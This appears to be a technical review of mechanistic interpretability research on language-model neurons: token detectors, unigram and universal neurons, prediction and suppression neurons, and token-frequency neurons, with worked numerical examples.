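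Some evidence of removal comes from models with separate matrices. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, information about the current and previous tokens disappears quickly in the early layers at the last token of names and of words that take several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like "north" or "east". The loss makes sense if the model has combined the pieces into a larger unit and no longer needs them, but it doesn't show that token detectors are responsible.

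Gerstner and Schütze's own measurements seem at first to show the opposite. They calculated the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The cosine is negative when a neuron removes the direction it detects. In all 12 models the median was positive in the early and middle layers and negative towards the end, so a typical early neuron strengthens the direction it detects.

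But rare neurons barely affect a median, and token detectors are only 0.2% of the neurons in the largest OPT model. Gurnee and colleagues also found early neurons with strongly opposed weights in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with cosines down to about −0.8. Unlike token detectors, these neurons are active on almost every input, but they suggest that early layers can cancel part of their input.

On balance, trigger suppression is poor evidence that a neuron stores a row of bigram counts, because an OPT model would need to suppress triggers even if its neurons held no information about particular word pairs.

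### Unigram neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues came across similar neurons in GPT-2 while asking whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which differed in their random starting weights. For each neuron i in one version, they calculated an excess correlation:

excess(i) = ¼ Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j) ]

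The sum runs over the other four models m, and j runs over the neurons in each. ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the activations of i and j over 100 million tokens of the Pile. For the baseline in the last term, Gurnee and colleagues first mixed the neurons of each layer of m with a random matrix.

The baseline is necessary because the best match among tens of thousands of neurons will correlate fairly well by chance. Mixing keeps the information in a layer but spreads it over all the neurons. A neuron therefore scores high only if the other models have a single neuron that does the same thing. If a neuron's best matches had an average correlation of 0.85 and its best mixed matches had an average of 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.65.

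Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its score is above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, which is 1.27%, although they report 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large.

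Universal neurons tend to be inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few. The most common type is the unigram neuron, GPT-2's version of a token detector, which activates on a particular word or part of a word. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers. Some respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found such universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Because they examined only universal neurons in this way, they would have missed a token detector that developed in just one of the five models.

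Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, even though one neuron with larger output weights could do the work of two. Gurnee and colleagues suggest several explanations, including weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Splitting a neuron into two with half the output weights each would halve the penalty on the output weights but double the penalty on the input weights. This would lower the total penalty only if the output penalty were originally more than twice the input penalty.

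Very few neurons had identical weights, which fits better with two other proposed explanations. The copies may respond to the same common word but differ on rarer inputs, or they may make independent errors that average out. In both cases, removing one neuron from such a group could have little effect even if the group as a whole matters. Comparing a single neuron with bigram counts could also understate how well the group matches those counts.

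Unigram neurons are also puzzling because the embedding matrix already has a separate vector for each token, where the model could store any information it needs about "weather". Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neurons create an "extended" embedding with more capacity. As evidence, they note that near-duplicate neurons respond differently to the several uses of a token such as "an".

This explanation is particularly plausible for GPT-2, which uses the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens. A unigram neuron could add information that helps the model process a token as input without changing how the model scores that token as a prediction. If this is their main purpose, unigram neurons should be less common in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Gurnee and colleagues don't report how many of Pythia's universal neurons are unigram neurons.

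They also found neurons that respond to the previous token, whatever the current one is. One activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They searched for more by repeating their unigram tests with the labels shifted by one position, and most of the neurons they found were in layers 4 to 6. These neurons depend on attention to copy the information from the previous position.

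Previous-token neurons differ from n-gram detectors, which respond to a particular combination of tokens, but they could still help with longer sequences. In the toy corpus from the start of this report, "mat" follows "on the" and "cat" follows "and the". A neuron that activates on the token after "on" could raise the score of "mat", correcting the bigram prediction made from "the". It is unclear whether real previous-token neurons do anything like this, because Gurnee and colleagues identified both these and the unigram neurons by their activations rather than their output effects. The clear output patterns they describe are mostly in later layers, where some neurons suppress a set of possible next tokens.

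### Which tokens get a unit of their own?

OPT's detectors cover about a fifth of the vocabulary, so one can ask what distinguishes those tokens from the rest. Newer evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, or feature, has its own activation, so researchers can look for features that respond to a single token, as they do with neurons.

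Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six models. They classed a feature as single-token if, among its 20 strongest activations, the second-highest was at least 30% below the highest, at least 60% came from variants of one word, and the top token was a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 of nearly 295,000 features met these conditions. Dropping the complete-word condition raised the count to 4,227.

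Words of medium frequency, such as "triangle", "sovereign" and "Manhattan", were the most likely to have their own feature. Of the single-token features in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 66.5% were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, compared with 26.7% of other features. Only 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common tokens. Cho and colleagues suggest that medium-frequency words are common enough to warrant their own feature, while the meaning of very common words depends more on context and rare words have to share features.

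This preference might come from the autoencoder as well as the model. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct vectors with a limited number of features, and reserving one for a rare word improves the reconstruction little overall. The results also depend heavily on the autoencoder used. By the same test, single-token features were about 46 times rarer in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size whose autoencoders came from different teams.

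About 91% of GPT-2 small's single-token features were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues link this to attention not yet having brought in information from other positions. An autoencoder there has little to represent besides the current token and its position, so it almost inevitably learns features for tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, where they used a different method to find the features, no layer had more than about 6% of the single-token features.

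The features also point in the opposite direction from OPT's detectors. For 89% of single-token features, the token the feature's direction promotes most is its own trigger. This doesn't contradict Voita and colleagues, because a feature describes something already in the residual stream, such as the embedding of the current token, while a neuron's output weights describe a change to the stream. The same model can therefore have a "weather" feature that points towards the word and a "weather" neuron that points away from it.

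Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, extended the search for n-gram detectors from transformers to Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. They compared it with GPT-2 small, looking for what they call activation subspaces, rather than neurons, that correlate with phrases such as "as a result". Most of these subspaces were in early layers in small Mamba models and nearer the middle in larger Mamba models. In GPT-2 small, they were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

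Mohan and colleagues' results for single tokens agree only partly with the earlier work. GPT-2's first layer had subspaces for most of the tokens detected in any layer, which fits with Gurnee and colleagues' unigram neurons, but the number of token-detecting subspaces stayed about the same across layers. Mohan and colleagues don't give exact thresholds for either kind of subspace, so their counts are hard to compare with those for OPT. They also identified the subspaces only by what activates them, so their results don't show whether a subspace for "as a result" promotes "of".

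### Does the model need them?

A neuron that responds to one token might still have little effect on the prediction. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested this for universal neurons in five versions of GPT-2 small by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. Using a smaller sample and judging each pair of models separately, they classed 4.7% to 5.7% of neurons as universal, depending on the stage of training.

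Removing the universal neurons in the first layer, where many unigram neurons are, increased the loss and the KL divergence most. But that layer also has universal neurons that respond to position rather than to tokens, and every later layer depends on its output. The experiment therefore shows that the first layer's universal neurons matter as a group, but not how much the unigram neurons contribute.

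Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons from GPT-2 small changed its predictions very little. This would mean that the model can do without about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. Their comparison between layers is safer to rely on than the one between universal and other neurons.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) ablated neurons in Pythia and selected those with the largest effect on the loss for rare tokens. These "rare token neurons" clearly matter for certain predictions, but this doesn't show that they are token detectors, because the test selects neurons by which next tokens they affect, not by which current tokens activate them.

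Cho and colleagues removed single-token features one at a time by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active. They then recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of these layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features that weren't tied to one token.

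The size of the effect varied widely. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the token's logit fell by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, which would reduce the token's odds by 2% and 23%. In the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average fall was 1.83, enough to reduce the odds by 84%. The effect also differed greatly between autoencoders for the same token in the same layer. Removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered its logit by 0.38 with one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and by 2.72 with another.

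A "weather" feature is active when "weather" is the current token, and the logit for "weather" at that position scores it as the next token. The experiment therefore measures how much the feature contributes to predicting "weather weather". Since that sequence almost never occurs, removing the feature could lower the logit and improve the prediction. The experiment doesn't directly measure the feature's effect on likelier next tokens, such as "patterns" or "conditions".

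The result does help explain OPT's detectors, though, because it shows that a token's own direction in the residual stream usually raises the score of that token coming next, even in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. A neuron that points away from its trigger could therefore be cancelling this increase. Testing whether the "weather" neuron also supplies bigram information would require ablating it, along with any near-duplicates, wherever "weather" occurs, and checking whether the probabilities of the words that usually follow "weather" fall in proportion to their bigram counts.

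## Which neurons raise or lower a set of tokens near the output?

Researchers identify token detectors by what activates them, but in later layers a neuron's effect on token scores is often easier to recognise than its trigger. Many late neurons raise or lower the scores of related tokens, such as years or second-person pronouns, and barely affect most of the vocabulary. The related tokens may be those that usually follow some trigger in the corpus, or a category that the model uses in many contexts.

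### Sorting neurons by the shape of their effects

Gurnee and colleagues computed W_U w_out for the universal neurons in GPT-2 and ran several hundred automatic tests on the results. Each test split the vocabulary in two by a property, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all capitals, and checked whether a neuron's effect differed between the two groups.

One prediction neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the same range, and another lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, which makes a new word more likely and a continuation of the current word less likely.

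Tests like these can only find sets that someone thought to test for. Two summary statistics, skew and kurtosis, can pick out such neurons without knowing which tokens are in the set. If z_t is the neuron's effect on token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these effects over the vocabulary, then

skew = average of ((z_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴

The third power keeps the sign, so skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. The fourth power is always positive and grows fast, so kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract 3 from the kurtosis, so that a normal distribution scores 0, and call the result excess kurtosis.

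Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a prediction neuron adds 1 to one of them and nothing to the others. The mean effect is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the raised token is 3 standard deviations above the mean and the others are a third of a standard deviation below it. The skew is (27 − 9/27)/10, or 2.67, and the kurtosis is (81 + 9/81)/10, or 8.11.

| Neuron | Effect on ten tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
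|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on one, 0 on nine | 0.09 | 2.67 | 8.11 |
| Suppression | −1 on one, 0 on nine | 0.09 | −2.67 | 8.11 |
| Partition | +1 on five, −1 on five | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis but differ in the sign of their skew. Partition neurons are instead distinguished by their variance. Their two-sided effect is partly a matter of convention, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a vocabulary of ten tokens, raising five logits by 1 and lowering the other five by 1 gives the same probabilities as raising the first five by 2.

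Real neurons also have small, apparently random effects on thousands of other tokens, so kurtosis is less sensitive than the toy case suggests. Suppose a neuron raises 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by five times the standard deviation of its effects on the others. If those other effects are normally distributed, the neuron's kurtosis is about 5.7. Doubling the increase raises the kurtosis to about 26. Gurnee and colleagues use a kurtosis of 10 as a cutoff in part of their analysis, which this neuron would meet only with the larger increase.

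Very small sets are even harder to detect. Only three tokens clearly stand out for the "weather" neuron in OPT-66B. If the noise in its scores has a standard deviation of about 0.02, these tokens are 5 or 6 standard deviations from the mean, but the kurtosis is still only about 3.05. A neuron that promotes a few common continuations of one word, as a store of bigram counts might, could therefore have about the same kurtosis as random noise. Kurtosis is better at finding neurons that strongly affect a larger set of tokens, and such sets are more likely to be categories.

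### Prediction first, suppression last

To see where these neurons are, Gurnee and colleagues examined every neuron in five versions of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They calculated the skew and kurtosis of the cosines between each neuron's output weights and the token vectors, instead of using its logit effects. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards. At the very end there is a sudden shift to many more suppression neurons. The pattern is very similar in all five versions and largely the same in the Pythia models.

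The rise after the midpoint could partly come from the method, since W_U may give the wrong list of tokens for an early neuron. An early neuron with a coherent effect might then have a low kurtosis. This error can't easily explain the shift at the end, which happens between layers that are all close to the output.

The counts also don't measure how much the neurons affect the output. A layer could have many suppression neurons that are rarely active and a few prediction neurons with large effects. Measuring the balance between suppression and prediction would require multiplying each neuron's list by its activations on real text.

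The pattern changes an earlier account of how MLPs work. In 2022, Geva and three colleagues argued that MLP layers "build predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary space". In their account, each neuron's output is a small update that raises a set of related tokens, and the updates add up to the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues limit this claim to late layers and add suppression. They propose that the model first makes positive predictions and then sharpens or calibrates them with suppression neurons.

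Because probabilities must sum to one, lowering a set of tokens always raises the others, so a model could promote "the" by suppressing the alternatives. But raising one small set and lowering another are different operations, and a list of each neuron's most promoted tokens would miss suppression, because the top of a suppression neuron's list is mostly noise.

### Why suppress tokens that are likely to come next?

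Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is more likely to activate when the next token is "1970" than when it is not a year.

They suggest that these neurons activate when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. This makes sense because suppressing years gains little when the model already gives them almost no probability. Suppose a year follows 60% of the time in some kind of context, but the rest of the model gives years a total probability of 80%. Lowering the logit of every year by 0.98 reduces that total to 60%. This adds 0.29 to the loss when a year follows and subtracts 0.69 when something else does. The average loss falls by about 0.10, even though the neuron lowers the correct token's logit 60% of the time.

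This explanation requires the rest of the model to be overconfident about years. Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-2 has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, and propose that they work as an ensemble. Each neuron would make a slightly wrong estimate of whether a year comes next, and the sum would be more reliable than any one estimate. If four estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, their average typically has an error half that size.

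The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. The weights show that the neurons have opposite effects, and the activations show that they respond to similar contexts. Neither shows that their errors are independent or that their sum is well calibrated. One could test calibration by mean-ablating all the neurons that suppress year tokens and checking whether the model then gives those tokens more probability than their actual frequency in those contexts.

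Suppression neurons may distort ablation experiments. Removing an earlier component that promotes years could make the suppression neurons less active, which would partly restore the years' score. Gurnee and colleagues mention this as a possible contribution to self-repair.

As with near-duplicate token detectors, a comparison with corpus counts should therefore cover the whole group of neurons. A suppression neuron alone could seem to contradict the corpus, because it lowers years in the same contexts where they are common, even when the group as a whole matches the corpus well.

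### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

The best-known prediction neuron promotes a single word, "an". In 2023, researchers investigated how the 36-layer GPT-2 Large predicts "an" instead of "a". The correct choice depends on the first sound of the next word, which isn't in the text yet.

The experiment required a prompt that made "an" the top prediction, which was surprisingly hard to find. The final prompt began with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" the top prediction.

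They first used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The difference between the logits of "an" and "a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31, counting from zero. They then used activation patching. They saved the activations from the "apple" prompt, ran the model on the "lemon" prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measured how much of the original difference between the two logits came back.

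Replacing the output of the whole MLP in layer 31 restored 49% of the difference, and replacing only neuron 892 in that layer restored 50%. The thousands of other neurons in the layer therefore had almost no net effect on this choice. Patching also suggested that the attention in layer 26 contributes, probably by bringing information about "apple" to the position of "picked".

One pair of prompts is little evidence of the neuron's general role, so the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens from the Pile through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The model ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred about 12,000 times. The researchers interpreted this as underprediction of "an", but a well-calibrated model could give the same result. If "an" has a 30% chance in some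 context and "a" has 60%, the model should rank "a" first every time.

The neuron's effect comes from its output weights, which have a much higher dot product with the vector for "an" than with those for almost all other tokens, except close variants such as "An". No other neuron in the model has as high a dot product with "an". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so the neuron roughly adds the embedding of "an" to the residual stream.

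A search for similar neurons found one in layer 28 that seemed to be dedicated to "though", but its activation predicted "though" poorly because it promotes "however" just as much. The researchers then looked for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match by a clear margin. For the five best pairs, the neuron's activation tracked how often its token was the top prediction.

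Which token best matches a neuron can depend on the measure used. The GPT-2 Large search used the dot product, while Gurnee and colleagues used the cosine for their counts by layer. Suppose a neuron's output weights are (1, 0), and two tokens have the vectors (2, 2) and (1, 0). By dot product, the neuron promotes the first token more (2 against 1), but by cosine it matches the second token better (1 against 0.71).

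The dot product, unlike the cosine, measures the change in the logit, but it favours tokens with long vectors. This may be why a few odd tokens kept appearing near the top of the lists for many neurons in the GPT-2 Large search. The cosine is better for finding the token a neuron points towards. A comparison with corpus counts should use the dot product, with a check that the result doesn't depend on a few unusually long vectors.

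The case also shows that a neuron's output weights reveal little about what it responds to. Both prompts end in "picked", so a bigram table would give the same prediction for both. The neuron distinguishes them by whether "apple" or "lemon" appears earlier in the sentence. Its activation depends on that word, several positions back, and on how the next word is likely to begin, even though its list of tokens looks as simple as an entry in a table of counts.

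### Gated neurons can do both

In the gated MLPs of most newer models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_in:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to GELU. The second factor can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and so can the activation. A gated neuron whose output weights have a large positive effect on year tokens will therefore raise them in some contexts and lower them in others.

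The skew therefore no longer separates prediction from suppression. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the skew but leaves the neuron's behaviour the same, because the two changes cancel. The sign of the skew after training is a matter of chance.

Gerstner and Schütze tried to correct the labels by multiplying the skew by the cosine between w_gate and w_in. The activation is usually positive when these two sets of input weights point in similar directions and usually negative when they point in opposite directions. They concede that this method is not very trustworthy. In one of their examples, a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has "again" at the negative end of its list and a cosine of −0.72, so under this method it is labeled a prediction neuron for "again". But its activation is often positive, which lowers "again", and its strongest activation in a sample of 20 million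 tokens was positive.

With this rule, Gerstner and Schütze counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, together about 0.5% of its 352,256 neurons. The total depends on a very strict cutoff, an excess kurtosis of about 231, which they chose so that no partition neuron would also count as a prediction or suppression neuron. They also fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance. We can't tell from these counts whether prediction and suppression neurons are rarer in OLMo-7B than in GPT-2, but most of them are again in the final layers.

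Comparing input and output weights suggests that most prediction neurons in OLMo-7B do more than amplify a prediction that earlier layers have already made. About a third of all neurons in the model are what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen a direction already in the residual stream when a second condition holds. Only 48 of the 1,319 prediction neurons are of this type. For 826 of the 1,319, the output weights are not close to either set of input weights.

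Their individual examples give an idea of what these neurons respond to:

| Promoted word | Example of a context with strong activation | What the weights detect |
|---|---|---|
| "there" | "here or" | Words such as "here" and "therein" |
| "well" | "Oh", before ", well" | Signs that "well" is already a candidate |
| "these" | The end of a sentence about how social media tools change | Words such as "today" and "nowadays" |
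| "when" | "at", where the text goes on "as soon as" | Time words, with "when" itself absent |

The neuron for "there" comes closest to matching a corpus transition, since "here or there" is a common phrase, but capturing that phrase requires at least a trigram. The others fit less well. After "Oh", the actual next token was a comma, so the neuron promoted "well" one position early. The neuron for "these" was active where "these days" would have made sense, but the text ended with a full stop. Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they looked easy to interpret, so neurons that are harder to interpret may behave differently.

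### Models that reuse their layers

Looped models run the same layers several times before making a prediction, which adds computation without adding parameters. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether and where prediction and suppression neurons occur in these models. The share of these neurons in successive layers tended to resemble that in ordinary models.

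In looped models, the location of prediction and suppression neurons depends on the design. Some looped models have a few final layers that run only once, after the loop, and these tend to contain most of these neurons. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, has no such layers. It runs all 24 of its layers four times, so its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block. At the end of each pass the residual stream is close to a prediction, and the early layers of the next pass have to convert it back into a form they can process. Blayney and colleagues saw this with the logit lens, which showed the accuracy of intermediate predictions first falling and then recovering within later passes.

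A prediction neuron in Ouro can therefore act four times for one token, with a different activation each time. Adding the four direct logit contributions would be misleading, because Ouro normalises the residual stream after each pass and the next pass partly undoes the prediction. Only the contribution from the last pass has the same meaning as in GPT-2.

### Splitting one neuron into several sets

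Most neurons don't raise or lower a single clear set of tokens. A neuron with low kurtosis might have no coherent effect on the output, or it might combine several coherent effects that are hard to tell apart. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating such mixtures using only the model's weights.

For a weight vector w, the method searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

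−λ·log(1 + K(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where K is the excess kurtosis and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards a v that affects a few tokens strongly, and the rest penalises a v that points away from w. The method then masks the tokens that stand out most in the result and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. They also mask certain badly trained tokens from the start, because the extreme lengths of these tokens' vectors would otherwise attract the search, much like the odd tokens in the GPT-2 Large study.

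Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that kurtosis is a sensible guide. They took neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had identified as encoding a single concept, and compared their kurtosis with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is a prediction neuron for two unrelated sets of tokens, and a single label based on its skew would hide one of them. The neuron is gated, so its activation can be positive or negative. A positive activation, for example on computer code with minus signs, promotes "negative" and "positive". A negative activation, as in "it wasn't until 1817", promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". "Wasn't" and "until" belong to different grammatical categories but are parts of the same phrase, as one would expect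 if the neuron had learned something about which words occur together.

To test whether the channels affect the output, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's output weights and inserted the remaining vector into a prompt that led the model to put it into words. The channel's own tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's answers. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a wide spread. The second result is more informative because it shows that the channels are at least partly separate. The first is not very surprising, since subtracting a direction weakens the tokens it points towards.

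However, an active neuron adds all of its output weights to the residual stream at once, so its direct logit contribution is the sum of the contributions from every channel and from the part of the weights the channels leave out. If one channel raises a token and others lower it, the neuron's net effect on that token may be zero. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the channels with the ranked token list for the undivided gate weights of 20 neurons in Gemma. About 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the undivided list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. If output weights behave similarly, activating the neuron barely changes the scores of many of the tokens in a channel.

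The search also looks specifically for coherent sets, so finding them this way is weaker evidence than finding them in the raw weights. The channels help describe what a neuron's weights contain, but a comparison with corpus counts should still use the whole list.

### A category or a transition?

A neuron that raises all years equally can match the shift from the unigram to the bigram distribution, even though 1990 is much more common than 1712. Suppose years make up 0.3% of a corpus but 6% of the tokens after "in", and that "in" doesn't change the relative frequencies of the years or of the other tokens. Every year is then 20 times as likely after "in" as in the corpus overall. The shift in log probability is log 20, or 3.00, for every year and log(0.94/0.997), or −0.06, for every other token.

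In general, if a trigger a makes a class C more likely without favouring any of its members, the shift for every member is

log [ p(C | a) / p(C) ]

and all other tokens share one slightly negative value. This is exactly the list of a prediction neuron. If the trigger makes the class less likely, the result is the list of a suppression neuron. A coherent set in the output weights is therefore compatible with a corpus transition, but it would fit "in", "since" and "born in" equally well. The weights record which tokens belong together, and the activation determines what they follow.

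Differences between years could provide more evidence about whether a neuron stores bigram counts or represents years as a category. English text often mentions decades, as in "the 1960s", which a tokenizer may split into "1960" and "s". A neuron that stored the bigram counts for "the" should then raise "1960" more than "1963", while a neuron for the category of years should raise both about equally. The published examples show that years stand out from other tokens, but not whether the differences between years follow the bigram counts for any particular preceding token.

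Judging by their activations, the prediction and suppression neurons that researchers have examined closely seem to hold categories that the model applies when the wider context makes them relevant. The "an" neuron responds differently to two prompts that end in the same word. Suppression neurons for years are more active when a year follows, and the OLMo neuron for "these" activates at the end of a sentence about the present day. Some of these neurons may still depend mainly on the current token. One could test this by grouping a neuron's activations by current token and measuring the fraction of their variance that the grouping explains. The fraction should be close to 1 for a neuron that applies a bigram transition and much lower for one that depends on the wider context.

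## Which neurons move the whole prediction towards or away from token frequency?

Prediction and suppression neurons change the scores of a small set of tokens. A few neurons in the last layer instead shift the scores of the whole vocabulary, moving each token by an amount that depends on how common it is. Raising common tokens and lowering rare ones generally moves a prediction towards the unigram distribution, which is the best guess when the context gives no information. Stolfo and colleagues discovered these token-frequency neurons in 2024. They tested them causally by measuring how much of each neuron's effect disappears when its influence on frequency is blocked.

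### The frequency direction

The frequency direction, v_freq, is the centred log unigram distribution, which Stolfo and colleagues computed from the Pile:

v_i = log p_i − average of log p

If all logits are equal, adding v_freq once gives exactly the unigram distribution. Adding it twice makes common tokens too likely.

Stolfo and colleagues first compared the entropy of Pythia 410M's predictions on 10,000 tokens of text with those predictions' KL divergence from the unigram distribution. The correlation was −0.63, so they concluded that the less certain the model is, the closer its prediction tends to be to the unigram distribution.

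Some of this correlation probably comes from how KL divergence is calculated. In the four-word vocabulary from the "weather" example, "the", "is", "forecast" and "patterns" have unigram probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A prediction that gives "the" 97% and the other words 1% each has a KL divergence of 1.15 from the unigram distribution. A prediction of 25% for every word has a divergence of 0.22, even though it contains no information about frequency. Any model would therefore show some negative correlation, because a confident prediction gives very little probability to most common tokens.

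### Blocking the route through frequency

The ablation experiment is better evidence. Stolfo and colleagues ran Pythia 410M on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They mean-ablated one last-layer neuron and recorded the new logits, l_abl, alongside the original logits, l. Then they put back the part of the change that lay along the frequency direction:

l_restored = l_abl + [(l·v − l_abl·v) / (v·v)]·v

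The restored logits have the same component along v_freq as the original logits, so any remaining difference comes from effects of the neuron other than shifting common tokens relative to rare ones.

In the four-word vocabulary, suppose that ablating a neuron lowers the two common words and raises the two rare ones:

| | the | is | forecast | patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_freq | 0.93 | 0.42 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
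| Original logits | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits after ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restored logits | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.24 |

The ablation changes the logits by −1, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. The dot product of this change with v_freq is −2.16, and v_freq·v_freq is 1.96, so the change contains −1.10 times v_freq. Removing that part almost restores the logits of "the" and "is". The rest of the change mainly raises "forecast" relative to "patterns", which frequency can't explain because the two words are equally common.

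The total effect, TE, is the average absolute change in loss after ablation. The direct effect, DE, is the same average computed with the restored logits. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through the frequency direction is then

share = 1 − DE/TE

If the text continues with "the" at one position and "forecast" at another, the ablation changes the loss by 1.00 at both. With the restored logits, the changes are 0.01 and 0.24, which average 0.13, so the share is 0.87.

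In the last layer of Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that strongly affect the KL divergence from the unigram distribution and whose effect on the loss comes in substantial part through the frequency component. They singled out five of the layer's 4,096 neurons (87, 417, 730, 2017 and 3412). Restoring the frequency component greatly reduced their effect on the loss.

Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small have similar neurons, with shares of about 0.6. About 40% of their effect therefore remains when the route through frequency is blocked, so these neurons also change the prediction in other ways. The token frequencies for GPT-2 are estimates from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText.

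Some neurons in both models had clearly negative shares. Blocking the frequency route increased their effect, so their influence on frequency normally cancels part of their other effects.

The projection gives every token the same weight, and most of the 50,000 or so tokens are rare. So a neuron could match v_freq well across thousands of rare tokens and still have a quite different effect on the few hundred tokens that make up most text. Measuring the effect on the loss partly corrects for this, because common tokens dominate the text that Stolfo and colleagues used.

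### Why suppressing common tokens can have opposite effects

Neuron 417, described earlier, suppresses common tokens. It still moves predictions on ordinary text closer to the unigram distribution, apparently because the model would give common tokens too much probability without it.

Suppose the rest of the model produces logits of 1.5 times v_freq in the four-word vocabulary. "The" then has a probability of 61%, although its frequency is 50%. A neuron that subtracts 0.5 times v_freq leaves logits equal to v_freq, so the prediction becomes the unigram distribution, which is less certain than the original prediction.

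The same subtraction can make a different prediction more certain. Suppose the text is repeating an earlier passage, and the model gives "forecast" 65% because that word came next the first time. Most of the remaining probability is on "the" and "is", so suppressing common words shifts probability from them to "forecast".

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron | Entropy | KL from unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
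| Too much weight on common words | 61%, 28%, 5%, 5% | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 0.98 to 1.17 | 0.04 to 0 |
| Repeated text | 20%, 10%, 65%, 5% | 11%, 7%, 77%, 6% | 0.98 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 1.07 |

The percentages are for "the", "is", "forecast" and "patterns", in that order.

Real predictions show the same reversal. On ordinary text, ablating neuron 417 lowered the entropy and improved the loss where the model's top prediction was correct, so the neuron makes the model less confident there. Stolfo and colleagues also repeated 100-token passages to make 200-token inputs. Four of the six token-frequency neurons they tracked became much more active during the repetition. Capping the activations of neurons 417, 3412 and 87 at their averages raised the entropy, so these neurons make the model more confident on repeated text.

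Capping neuron 417 slightly raised the loss on tokens the model had predicted well and lowered it more on tokens it had predicted badly. The neuron therefore lowers the loss when the repetition continues and raises it when the model assigns high probability to the wrong token.

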